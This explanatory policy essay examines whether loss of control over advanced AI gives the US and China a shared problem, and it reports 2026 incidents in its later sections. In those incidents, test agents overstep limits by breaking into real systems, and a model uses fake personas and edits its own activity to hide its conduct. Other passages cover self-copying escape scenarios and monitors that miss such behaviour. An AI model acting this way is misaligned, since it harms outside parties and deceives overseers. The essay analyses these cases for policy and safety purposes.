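# Whether losing control of advanced AI also means losing control over how rival states use it

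## Three kinds of control over AI

Some writers on AI policy argue that if nobody can reliably control advanced artificial intelligence (AI), then no government can control what other governments do with it, so rivals such as the United States and China share a problem. "Control" can mean three things in that argument: the ability of the people who build or run an AI system to direct, correct and stop it; the ability of a government or company to decide who gets a system; or the ability of one government to limit how another uses the AI it already has. A government can have any one of these without the others, so it matters which one people mean by "losing control".

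### Models, weights and agents

An AI model learns a task from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. As Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), almost all modern AI of note rests on neural networks, mathematical structures made up of billions or trillions of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, called weights, to improve the network's score on some task. The resulting model may work extremely well, but nobody can read through its weights to find out what it will do, as a programmer often can with ordinary code.

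Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, says the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model takes far less compute, so anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it without its maker's help or permission. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Abilities can also spread without the weights through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

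A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To make an agent, developers give the model a goal and add software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result and acts again, with little or no human help. Its work can take effect without anyone checking it first, so Bengio and colleagues expect an agent's mistakes to do more harm than those of a system that only writes text for people to read.

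Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable people at most mental work. Aguirre finds the usual phrase "human-level AI" too vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, and instead requires high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in the same system. A chess program plays better than any person but can do nothing else, so it fails on generality. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work, though by how much is less settled. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a definition from writers who compare superintelligence with the most gifted individuals but expect it to surpass all of humanity combined. These two standards are far apart, since a large organisation might still be able to supervise a machine that was only cleverer than each of its members.

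### Operator control

Operator control is the ability of those who build or run an AI system to direct, correct and stop it. Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that superintelligence would absorb power from people rather than grant it. The essay also gives a good checklist of five properties that it says human control must have to be meaningful. The names below are Aguirre's, and a hypothetical agent that orders medicines for a hospital illustrates the properties.

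- Comprehensibility: the pharmacists can find out what the agent is doing and why.
- Goal modification: they can change its aim, say from the lowest price to the fastest delivery, and it then pursues the new aim.
- Behavioural boundaries: there are things it does not do, such as spend above a limit, even where they would help it reach the goal.
- Decision override: a pharmacist can cancel a single order and leave the rest alone.
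- Emergency shutdown: the staff can stop the whole agent at once, and it stays stopped.

An operator can have some of these kinds of control and lack others. Comprehensibility is weak for every large model, because nobody can yet fully explain what its weights do, but a company can switch off a model on its own servers without understanding it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition leaves out understanding. Aguirre's longer list suits relations between states better, because a government that must answer to its neighbours for what its systems do has to know what they are doing.

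Perfect obedience would be the wrong standard for control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats the paradox that no system can obey the order "Disobey me". A person doesn't have to approve every action either. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), fixed permissions, automatic monitoring and well-tested emergency procedures can do much of the work, provided that the people responsible still have enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond and a working way to stop the system. A manager who approves decisions without being able to judge them has very little control.

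Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. It is different from control, though Aguirre complains that people often confuse the two. The hospital's agent might pursue exactly the aims the pharmacists intend and have no off switch, or it might have bad aims and permissions too narrow to act on them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws the line less firmly. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control requires the capacity to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and enough agreement between the goals of the system's parts. The owners of a badly misaligned agent would therefore have already lost some control, even if they have locked it in, because they do not get the medicines. The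 disagreement is partly about what is being controlled. Aguirre is concerned with control of the machine, which is also what operator control means, while Chin and colleagues are concerned with control of the things people want the machine for.

### Control over access and over a rival's use

Control over access is the ability of a government or company to decide who can obtain or run a system. A company that offers its model only over the internet can turn away customers from a particular country or close an account it distrusts. It can do this even if its own engineers don't understand why the model behaves as it does.

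Control over a rival's use is one government's ability to limit what another does with AI that the other already has. Suppose two nuclear powers promise each other that no AI will decide on a missile launch. If both keep the promise, each has limited the other's use of AI, though neither can log in to the other's systems, read their weights or switch them off. Governments exert this kind of control by influencing officials and generals through bargains, threats and inspections. Washington and Beijing would each like to limit what the other does with AI, and neither has any special claim to be the one in control.

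Different people usually hold these three kinds of control. Engineers hold operator control. Company managers, licensing offices and customs officers control access. Diplomats and armed forces control a rival's use, if anyone does.

The phrase "loss of control" has also long been ambiguous in nuclear safety. Stix and colleagues looked at how other dangerous industries use it and found that in the nuclear field it can refer to a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or to radioactive material lost by its licensed holder. One can happen without the other, since fuel can go missing from a site whose reactor is running properly. AI presents both problems, and model weights are easier to steal than fuel because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

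### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's effective direction and nobody can readily restore it. Definitions vary widely in strictness. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases an emergency response scheme on that distinction. The European code's definition is much broader. Stix and colleagues describe an AI coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This is arguably loss of control under the European definition, but not under the stricter one, because people easily regained control.

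They propose a scale with three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance. Money is a crude measure for this, as they more or less concede, but the scale at least gives people different terms for a lost database and human extinction.

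The word "anyone" in the definition of loss of control separates it from misuse, which is harm done by people directing an AI system that works as they wish. If a spy copies a model's weights and runs them abroad, the spy, not the developer, directs that copy. Misuse requires operator control, so improving that control does not prevent misuse, and it makes misuse by malicious operators more effective. In a mixed case, an attacker hides instructions on a web page so that an agent reading it acts against its own user. This is still misuse, because the attacker has gained some of the control that the user lost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems among the routes to loss of control. The release may be misuse, and loss of control begins when the person responsible can no longer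 call the system back.

In an accident, unlike misuse, nobody wants the harm, and unlike in loss of control, people can stop the system and repair it. Most AI failures are accidents, such as false statements, faulty code and bad advice. An accident can become loss of control if the attempt to stop it fails. Stix and colleagues argue that this could happen even if developers had solved the alignment problem, because ordinary malfunctions would still occur occasionally.

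A government that fails to regulate its own AI companies has a different problem, because the companies may have excellent operator control but use it for ends the government dislikes or has not considered. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. A legislature that has neglected the matter can still pass a law, and engineers will be able to carry it out, as they could not after a loss of control.

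### Sudden and gradual loss

People often picture loss of control as a single event, in which a system escapes its restraints and nobody can stop it. Control can also be lost slowly, through what *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes as drift, dependency and the displacement of people from the systems that govern collective life. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* makes a related distinction between active and passive loss. In active loss, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or feel competitive pressure, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee in practice. Passive loss is nearly always gradual, but active loss could be gradual too if a system undermined its overseers slowly.

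Dependence on an AI system can make the authority to shut it down unusable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that an organisation may keep this authority and yet have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. Suppose AI agents have balanced a national electricity grid for ten years, and the engineers who once did the job have retired. The shutdown switch still works, but nobody dares to use it because there is no one left to balance the grid. An inspector who looked only at the switch would pass this grid for emergency shutdown on Aguirre's checklist, so the five properties have to describe what operators can do without unacceptable harm, as well as what they are authorised to do.

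Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and with systems far below superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues leave passive loss out of their chapter on loss of control and cover part of it under human autonomy, so the doubts about likelihood they report in the loss-of-control chapter concern only active loss. The omission is serious for rival governments, since a defence ministry may hand decisions to AI chiefly because it believes its rival has already done so.

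### Three test cases

A developer tests an agent's hacking skill by having it attack a practice network. The network is mistakenly connected to the internet, and the agent uses the connection to break into a real company's computers. Nobody intended this, so it is not misuse. Behavioural boundaries have failed, and if the staff learn of the break-in from the logs a week later, comprehensibility has failed too. But because they can still stop the agent for good, operator control has failed only in part, and this is not loss of control in the strict sense. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, it is a deviation unless the damage is enormous. This assessment would change if the agent had copied its own weights to outside machines and kept running there. As it is, control over access is intact, because no outsider has obtained the model. If the victim is in another country, however, its government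 sees an attack from abroad and has no quick way to find out whether anybody ordered it.

A regime that watches its citizens with an obedient model has operator control, because its officials can question the model, point it at new targets, overrule it and turn it off. Bengio and colleagues mention in passing that systems built to help a government make sense of vast streams of data could also serve surveillance and social control. Calling this misuse requires a judgement about the officials' purposes, but we can tell that they have operator control without one. The citizens have lost much of the control over their own lives to other people rather than to the AI, and better alignment would make their position worse. A foreign government that objects might earlier have refused to supply the chips or the model. Once the regime has both, that government can only seek control over a rival's use.

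The downloaded model is the hardest of the three to classify. Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". Users can remove the safeguards more easily than if the model ran on its maker's servers, and they can run it where nobody monitors them. The maker has permanently given up control over access and any operator control over other people's copies. Yet everyone who runs a copy can direct it and switch it off. The European wording is ambiguous because "a model" might mean the published weights, which nobody can shut down everywhere, or a single running copy, which its user can shut down. If the test is whether systems act outside anyone's direction, publishing the weights is not in itself a loss of control, because thousands of strangers still direct their own copies. Some of them may work for rival governments, and any of them may later start an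 agent that they cannot stop.

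## The argument, premise by premise

The argument has five steps.

1. Nobody who builds or runs advanced AI can reliably control it.
2. If its operators cannot control it, other governments cannot control it either.
3. Advanced AI will spread to other countries, or they will build their own.
4. Nothing else a government might try, such as export controls, treaties or threats, will hold its rivals back.
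5. So rival governments face a shared problem.

### Who argues this

Few writers defend all five steps, but several defend some of them. Aguirre takes the strongest position on operator control, calling it "essentially unattainable" for superintelligence. He argues that control is adversarial, with people trying to restrain something faster and more strategic than themselves. In his view, even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and too deeply for human orders to mean much.

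Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, makes a weaker version of the claim. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes him as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which leaves open the possibility that someone will find one. If Hubinger is right and Aguirre is wrong, the argument holds only until that happens, and a government would benefit from gaining time.

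Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, comes closest to making the whole argument, in an attack on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists losing control of AI among its main risks and also fears leaving the technology to authoritarian powers. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. Bauschard then applies the same reasoning to the United States: if AI becomes so powerful, "why should we assume the United States will still control it?"

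This criticism is only partly fair to Amodei. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk misalignment and, "even if they avoid those risks", will be able to dominate democracies militarily. He can fear both outcomes without contradiction. His claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" the same risks is weaker, since he wrote the essay partly because AI agents at OpenAI, an American company, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

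Other writers reach the conclusion without claiming that AI is uncontrollable. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, lists misaligned AI among several dangers to both countries, including terrorists who use AI and military systems that start a war by mistake. Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, wants the United States to compete hard while negotiating. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, goes further and wants the two countries to treat safety as a shared priority instead of racing for dominance.

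Dodge and Hochberg (2026) doubt that shared rules would help. They argue that China takes the benefits of international agreements and uses its national power to block enforcement, so new rules on AI would mostly bind the United States. Someone could accept this objection to shared rules and still think that both countries face a common danger.

### Why the second step does not follow

In the second step, "control it" is ambiguous. If it means controlling the system, the step is plausible, because a foreign ministry without the weights or the logs is unlikely to do better at steering an AI than engineers who have both and still fail. But the conclusion about rivals is about controlling what a government does with the system, and losing control of the system does not imply losing control of that.

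Suppose a country builds a fleet of drones whose AI sometimes picks the wrong target, and neither its own engineers nor a neighbour's can find the fault. The neighbour can still get the fleet grounded by offering a treaty, paying the country or threatening to retaliate, because grounding the fleet only requires a government that can decide not to launch.

Even the more plausible reading has exceptions, because an outsider may be willing to stop a system that its owner depends on too much to stop. For example, an enemy that wants a blackout would switch off the AI that keeps a country's electricity grid running.

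If advanced AI spreads everywhere and nothing else can hold rivals back, then no government can limit what another does with AI, even if every system obeys its operators perfectly. Steps 3 and 4 are enough to show this without the claim that AI is uncontrollable. That claim matters instead because it might give rival states a shared problem. Two countries with obedient AI armies threaten each other, as countries with ordinary armies do, and what harms one may suit the other. An AI that escapes everyone's control could harm both countries, which neither would want.

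### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI

Operator control and control over access can each exist without the other, as the cases in this table illustrate.

| | Someone decides who can obtain it | Nobody decides who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can direct and stop it | Nuclear weapons | An open-weight chatbot |
| Operators cannot direct or stop it | A contagious pathogen, kept in a locked laboratory | A hypothetical uncontrollable AI that has copied itself to outside computers |

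Nuclear weapons are the best-controlled case. Yang (2026) points out in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that they belong to a handful of states, sit in known places and are controlled through chains of command. Yet neither the United States nor Russia can operate the other's missiles. Any control either has over the other's use comes from threats and treaties, so even a government with excellent control of its own arsenal has to obtain control over a rival's use separately.

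With an open-weight chatbot, each user can direct and stop their own copy, but the maker cannot choose the users. By contrast, nobody can aim a pathogen at one city or call it back once it infects the public, but governments can decide who handles the samples. The known remaining stocks of smallpox virus, for example, are in two laboratories, one American and one Russian.

Germ weapons are also a counterexample to the second step. Nobody can control how an epidemic spreads, yet governments have limited each other's use of disease as a weapon. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969 partly because their effects might be uncontrollable, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union secretly broke that treaty, so the restraint was far from complete.

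Both cases in the bottom row can change columns. A pathogen that leaks from the laboratory belongs in the right column, where nobody decides who gets it. An uncontrollable AI that is still on its maker's locked servers belongs in the left column, with the samples in the freezer. Whether it stays there depends on how secure the servers are, and perhaps on what the system does.

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons are usually thinking about access. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, liken AI chips to uranium, because a state that secures the key material can bargain over it and keep it from others. Sullivan sees some merit in the comparison but lists several ways AI is harder to handle. For example, inspectors can distinguish a power station from a bomb fairly clearly, whereas the same AI model can help with both research and killing. Another difficulty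 is that, in the United States, competing private companies build the strongest systems.

Yang prefers the comparison with a pathogen because AI spreads so fast through ordinary commerce. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. This is good evidence that AI spreads, but not that users have lost control of it. The pathogen comparison makes the two easy to confuse, because an epidemic both spreads and is hard to control. It overstates the danger in one respect, since a virus needs only people to infect, while a large AI model needs powerful computers that someone owns and pays to run. But it also leaves out the danger that an AI could plan where to go next, which a virus can't do.

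### If built-in limits fail in any hands

An extra premise might still save the second step. One candidate starts from the fact that developers limit what people can do with a model by training it to refuse certain requests, such as a request to help plan an attack on a power station. Refusing is a behaviour like any other, so if developers cannot make a model's behaviour reliable, its refusals will sometimes fail too, in Beijing or in Boston. Hendrycks and colleagues say that safeguards for current systems have only limited reliability.

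Misuse and loss of control are loosely linked. Amodei (2026) gives them partly different causes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Misuse depends on the safeguards developers add and how they test them. Loss of control depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A company could therefore block dangerous requests with a separate filter, which might work well even if the model itself behaved badly.

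Limits on use can also fail long before a model becomes uncontrollable. Suppose a model's refusals fail once in 10,000 attempts. An ordinary user will probably never see a failure, but a ministry that sends 100,000 versions of a forbidden request can expect about ten answers. A developer might reasonably claim to control such a model even though it could not rely on the refusals to stop a determined government.

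So the premise is sound, but its scope is narrow. A rival that has the weights can strip out the refusals anyway, and a rival that built its own model never had to accept foreign limits. The premise matters only when a government uses a model that someone else runs or has sealed, and even then the supplier may still be able to cut off the service. The premise also doesn't apply to restraints that work on people or equipment. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that can report their location, and such a chip would work the same way whatever the model running on it did.

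### If the system spreads itself

The next possibility is that the AI system spreads itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to stop people from turning it off, because being off would defeat almost any aim it had. It could copy itself across the internet, much as computer viruses do. They also cite a scenario from Lukas Gloor's 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. In it, the AI sends its source code, with instructions for building it, to foreign governments, preferably those with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promises to help them dominate the world. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped system that keeps copies of itself in scattered data centres and supports itself with money stolen by hacking, as North Korea partly does.

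This premise would link operator control to control over access, which the table treats separately. If losing operator control can cause a loss of control over access, it becomes much more plausible that the system will reach other countries. Without the premise, an uncontrollable AI could remain on locked servers, where it would be a problem for its owner but of little concern abroad.

But to spread, the AI must get its weights past its maker's security and find computers powerful enough to run them. In Gloor's version, it must also find a government willing to trust a system that has just escaped its maker. None of this is impossible for a superintelligence, and some of it may be easy, but the premise supports at most the claim that an uncontrolled system may spread.

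Amodei described a less exotic danger. In September 2026 he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a swarm would reach other countries even if no foreign government invited or supported it.

Gloor's scenario still doesn't establish that governments cannot restrain one another. If the government that accepts the offer can direct the AI, then somebody controls it, and other states can bargain with that government or threaten it. If it can't, bargaining with it may achieve little, but then the government is hosting the AI more than using it. The scenario does support the conclusion, though. The governments most likely to accept have little to lose, which hardly describes the United States or China. Both would have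 reason to fear a deal between a desperate third state and an AI that one of them had built.

### If one state's loss endangers all

Hendrycks and colleagues supply the most useful added premise, that a state which loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority "jeopardizes the security of all states". They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if research overall went only ten times faster than today, it would fit a decade of progress into a year. Nobody could safely rehearse the later stages, and they think a state that ran the process at full speed would very probably lose control. If the AI then made a contagious weapon, it would endanger even countries that had never built AI.

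This premise makes the second step unnecessary, though it doesn't fix it. If nobody can reliably control advanced AI, and one state's loss of control endangers the rest, then every government has a reason to care how well the others control their systems, whether or not it can do anything about those systems.

The spread of AI then also matters because each additional project is another place where control could fail. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If one failure is enough, the least cautious project may determine the outcome for everyone.

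The premise is too broad, since most failures stay small. An AI agent that wipes its owner's database does not threaten a foreign state. The premise applies to failures that are severe, hard to reverse and able to cross a border, and the case for expecting those rests mostly on systems more capable than today's. It also covers a slower loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces without AI would be outmatched, so one country's decision to automate pressures its rivals to do the same and can endanger them even if no AI system escapes.

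A larger difficulty is that, as Hendrycks and colleagues say in their next sentence, the same state also threatens its peers' survival if it succeeds in controlling a highly capable AI. Both rivals are in danger if either loses control, but a state that keeps control gains from it. How far two governments' interests overlap therefore depends on which outcome they expect. If both shared Aguirre's view, they would have almost nothing to race for, but a government that expects its rival's engineers to keep control will see an ordinary military threat.

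Even governments that agree about the danger may disagree about what to do. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of disaster above one in ten, because falling behind would seem worse. Writers who all accept that losing control would be a disaster for everyone also recommend very different policies. Hendrycks and colleagues propose threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays Rendall and colleagues criticise, argued that the risk of misalignment was a reason for the United States to race, since a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that a government bent on dominance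 might never use its lead that way.

### The argument from Beijing

None of the five steps mentions a particular country, so the logic is the same if Beijing makes the argument and Washington is the rival, but how convincing each premise looks does change.

Beijing needs no forecast to accept that advanced AI will be built elsewhere, because American companies already have the strongest systems. It can also more easily accept that other restraints will fail. China has some leverage through its export controls on rare earths, which Sullivan mentions and chipmakers need, but the United States is the country trying to slow its rival by restricting chips. And if one state's loss of control endangers every state, the one most likely to cause the disaster soon is the one with the most capable AI. Amodei worries about careless Chinese projects, but a Chinese official reading about the incidents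 of summer 2026 could reasonably worry more about American ones.

The premise about control is the most doubted in Beijing. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. Opinion may be shifting. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that a November 2026 article in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take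 AGI seriously but not superintelligence. People who expect AI to match humans but not surpass them have much less reason to think it uncontrollable.

Each side also distrusts the other's appeals to a common danger. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which a reader in Beijing may take as a request to stay behind. Dodge and Hochberg likewise suspect that China's proposals for international rules are meant to hold the United States back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that American efforts to slow Chinese AI could provoke a conflict and undo progress towards a global framework for safety. Even mistaken suspicions can do harm, because a government that thinks a safety proposal is a trick has little reason to examine the danger it addresses.

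The case for racing looks much the same from Beijing. An older commentary in the South China Morning Post, *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, concluded that Beijing has to try to win the race, even if it might release something it can't control. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, at least in public, but think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that there is a race. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it has one last chance to act before the advantage becomes permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would not simply wait while an American project tried to build superintelligence, whether it feared that the Americans would lose control of the system or keep it.

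## How well developers control their strongest systems

The first step of the argument is that nobody who builds or runs advanced AI can reliably control it. This claim became easier to test in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real outside systems that nobody meant them to access, mostly during tests of their hacking skill.

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to learn what a malicious user could do with it. In a typical test, called a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in the public version to measure the model's full ability. With the filters off, they rely on a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to keep the attack harmless.

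### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents instead left one another messages in a shared software store, got onto the internet and searched for answers. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where one of them planned to copy a dataset related to the test.

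OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, which made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI concludes that the agents rarely gave up, even when a problem looked impossible. Most of the agents had already worked out the right flag from public code, but they kept attacking because they assumed in their reasoning that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

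The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

The agents behaved differently from one another. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. A developer who had tested only a few of these agents could have badly misjudged the rest.

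OpenAI could have acted much earlier. One of its teams saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the security team wiped the board while responding to an outage, without realizing what it was, and the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. The alert that led OpenAI to shut the agents down came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.

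OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and judged the agents' behaviour misaligned, but it also blamed its own precautions. The monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In later tests, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI produced both figures itself, after it knew what to look for. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the missed warnings in May and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

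### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins by versions of its model Claude, and a later search found a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In all four cases, Claude had to capture a flag and was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

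| Model | What it did | Known harm | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, in four runs | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of company data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library | 15 outside systems ran the package, and the model used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
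| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to that company's systems | Recognised the target as real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | No worse than the other three, on a first assessment | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

In July Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgement and instead blamed biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

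The company based this partly on an experiment in which staff restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. The research model, which had shown restraint the first time, continued the attack in most reruns.

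This matters for comprehensibility, the first property on Aguirre's checklist. Anthropic had the weights and the full transcripts, yet within two months it changed its mind about why its models had acted as they did. One of its new monitors checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. Anthropic found that this monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Another set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

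### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* records 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. A misconfigured connection can't explain these actions, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

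In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It used several invented people to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, and its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

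AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs its instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, and nobody had explicitly told the agents not to deceive people. But the same behaviour appeared in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The conduct was worse in one respect than in the company's own four incidents, where Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment.

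In October AISI published a follow-up in which it replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test has not become easier to control.

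### Meta, Google and cases that came out late

Much less is public about the incidents at Meta and Google, too little to judge how much harm their models did or whether either company saw more in it than a faulty set-up. Both companies have confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests. CNN reported in August that Meta's had entered one company's systems, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's had entered three. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who says that Meta's test, like Anthropic's, was accidentally connected to the internet. Martin thinks the incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored."

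Some incidents came to light only because outsiders found them. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the Australian authorities did not hear about this until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

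Australia is an ally of the United States, and the harm seems to have been slight. Officials in Beijing would have been slower to believe that nobody had ordered such an intrusion.

### OpenAI's pauses and its new containment rules

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 20 September, a research model that should have been offline contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually. OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and said the research model would not resume training.

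By the end of September, OpenAI had published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a training run is safe enough to continue. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

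Under the containment rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, models train without internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is designed to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

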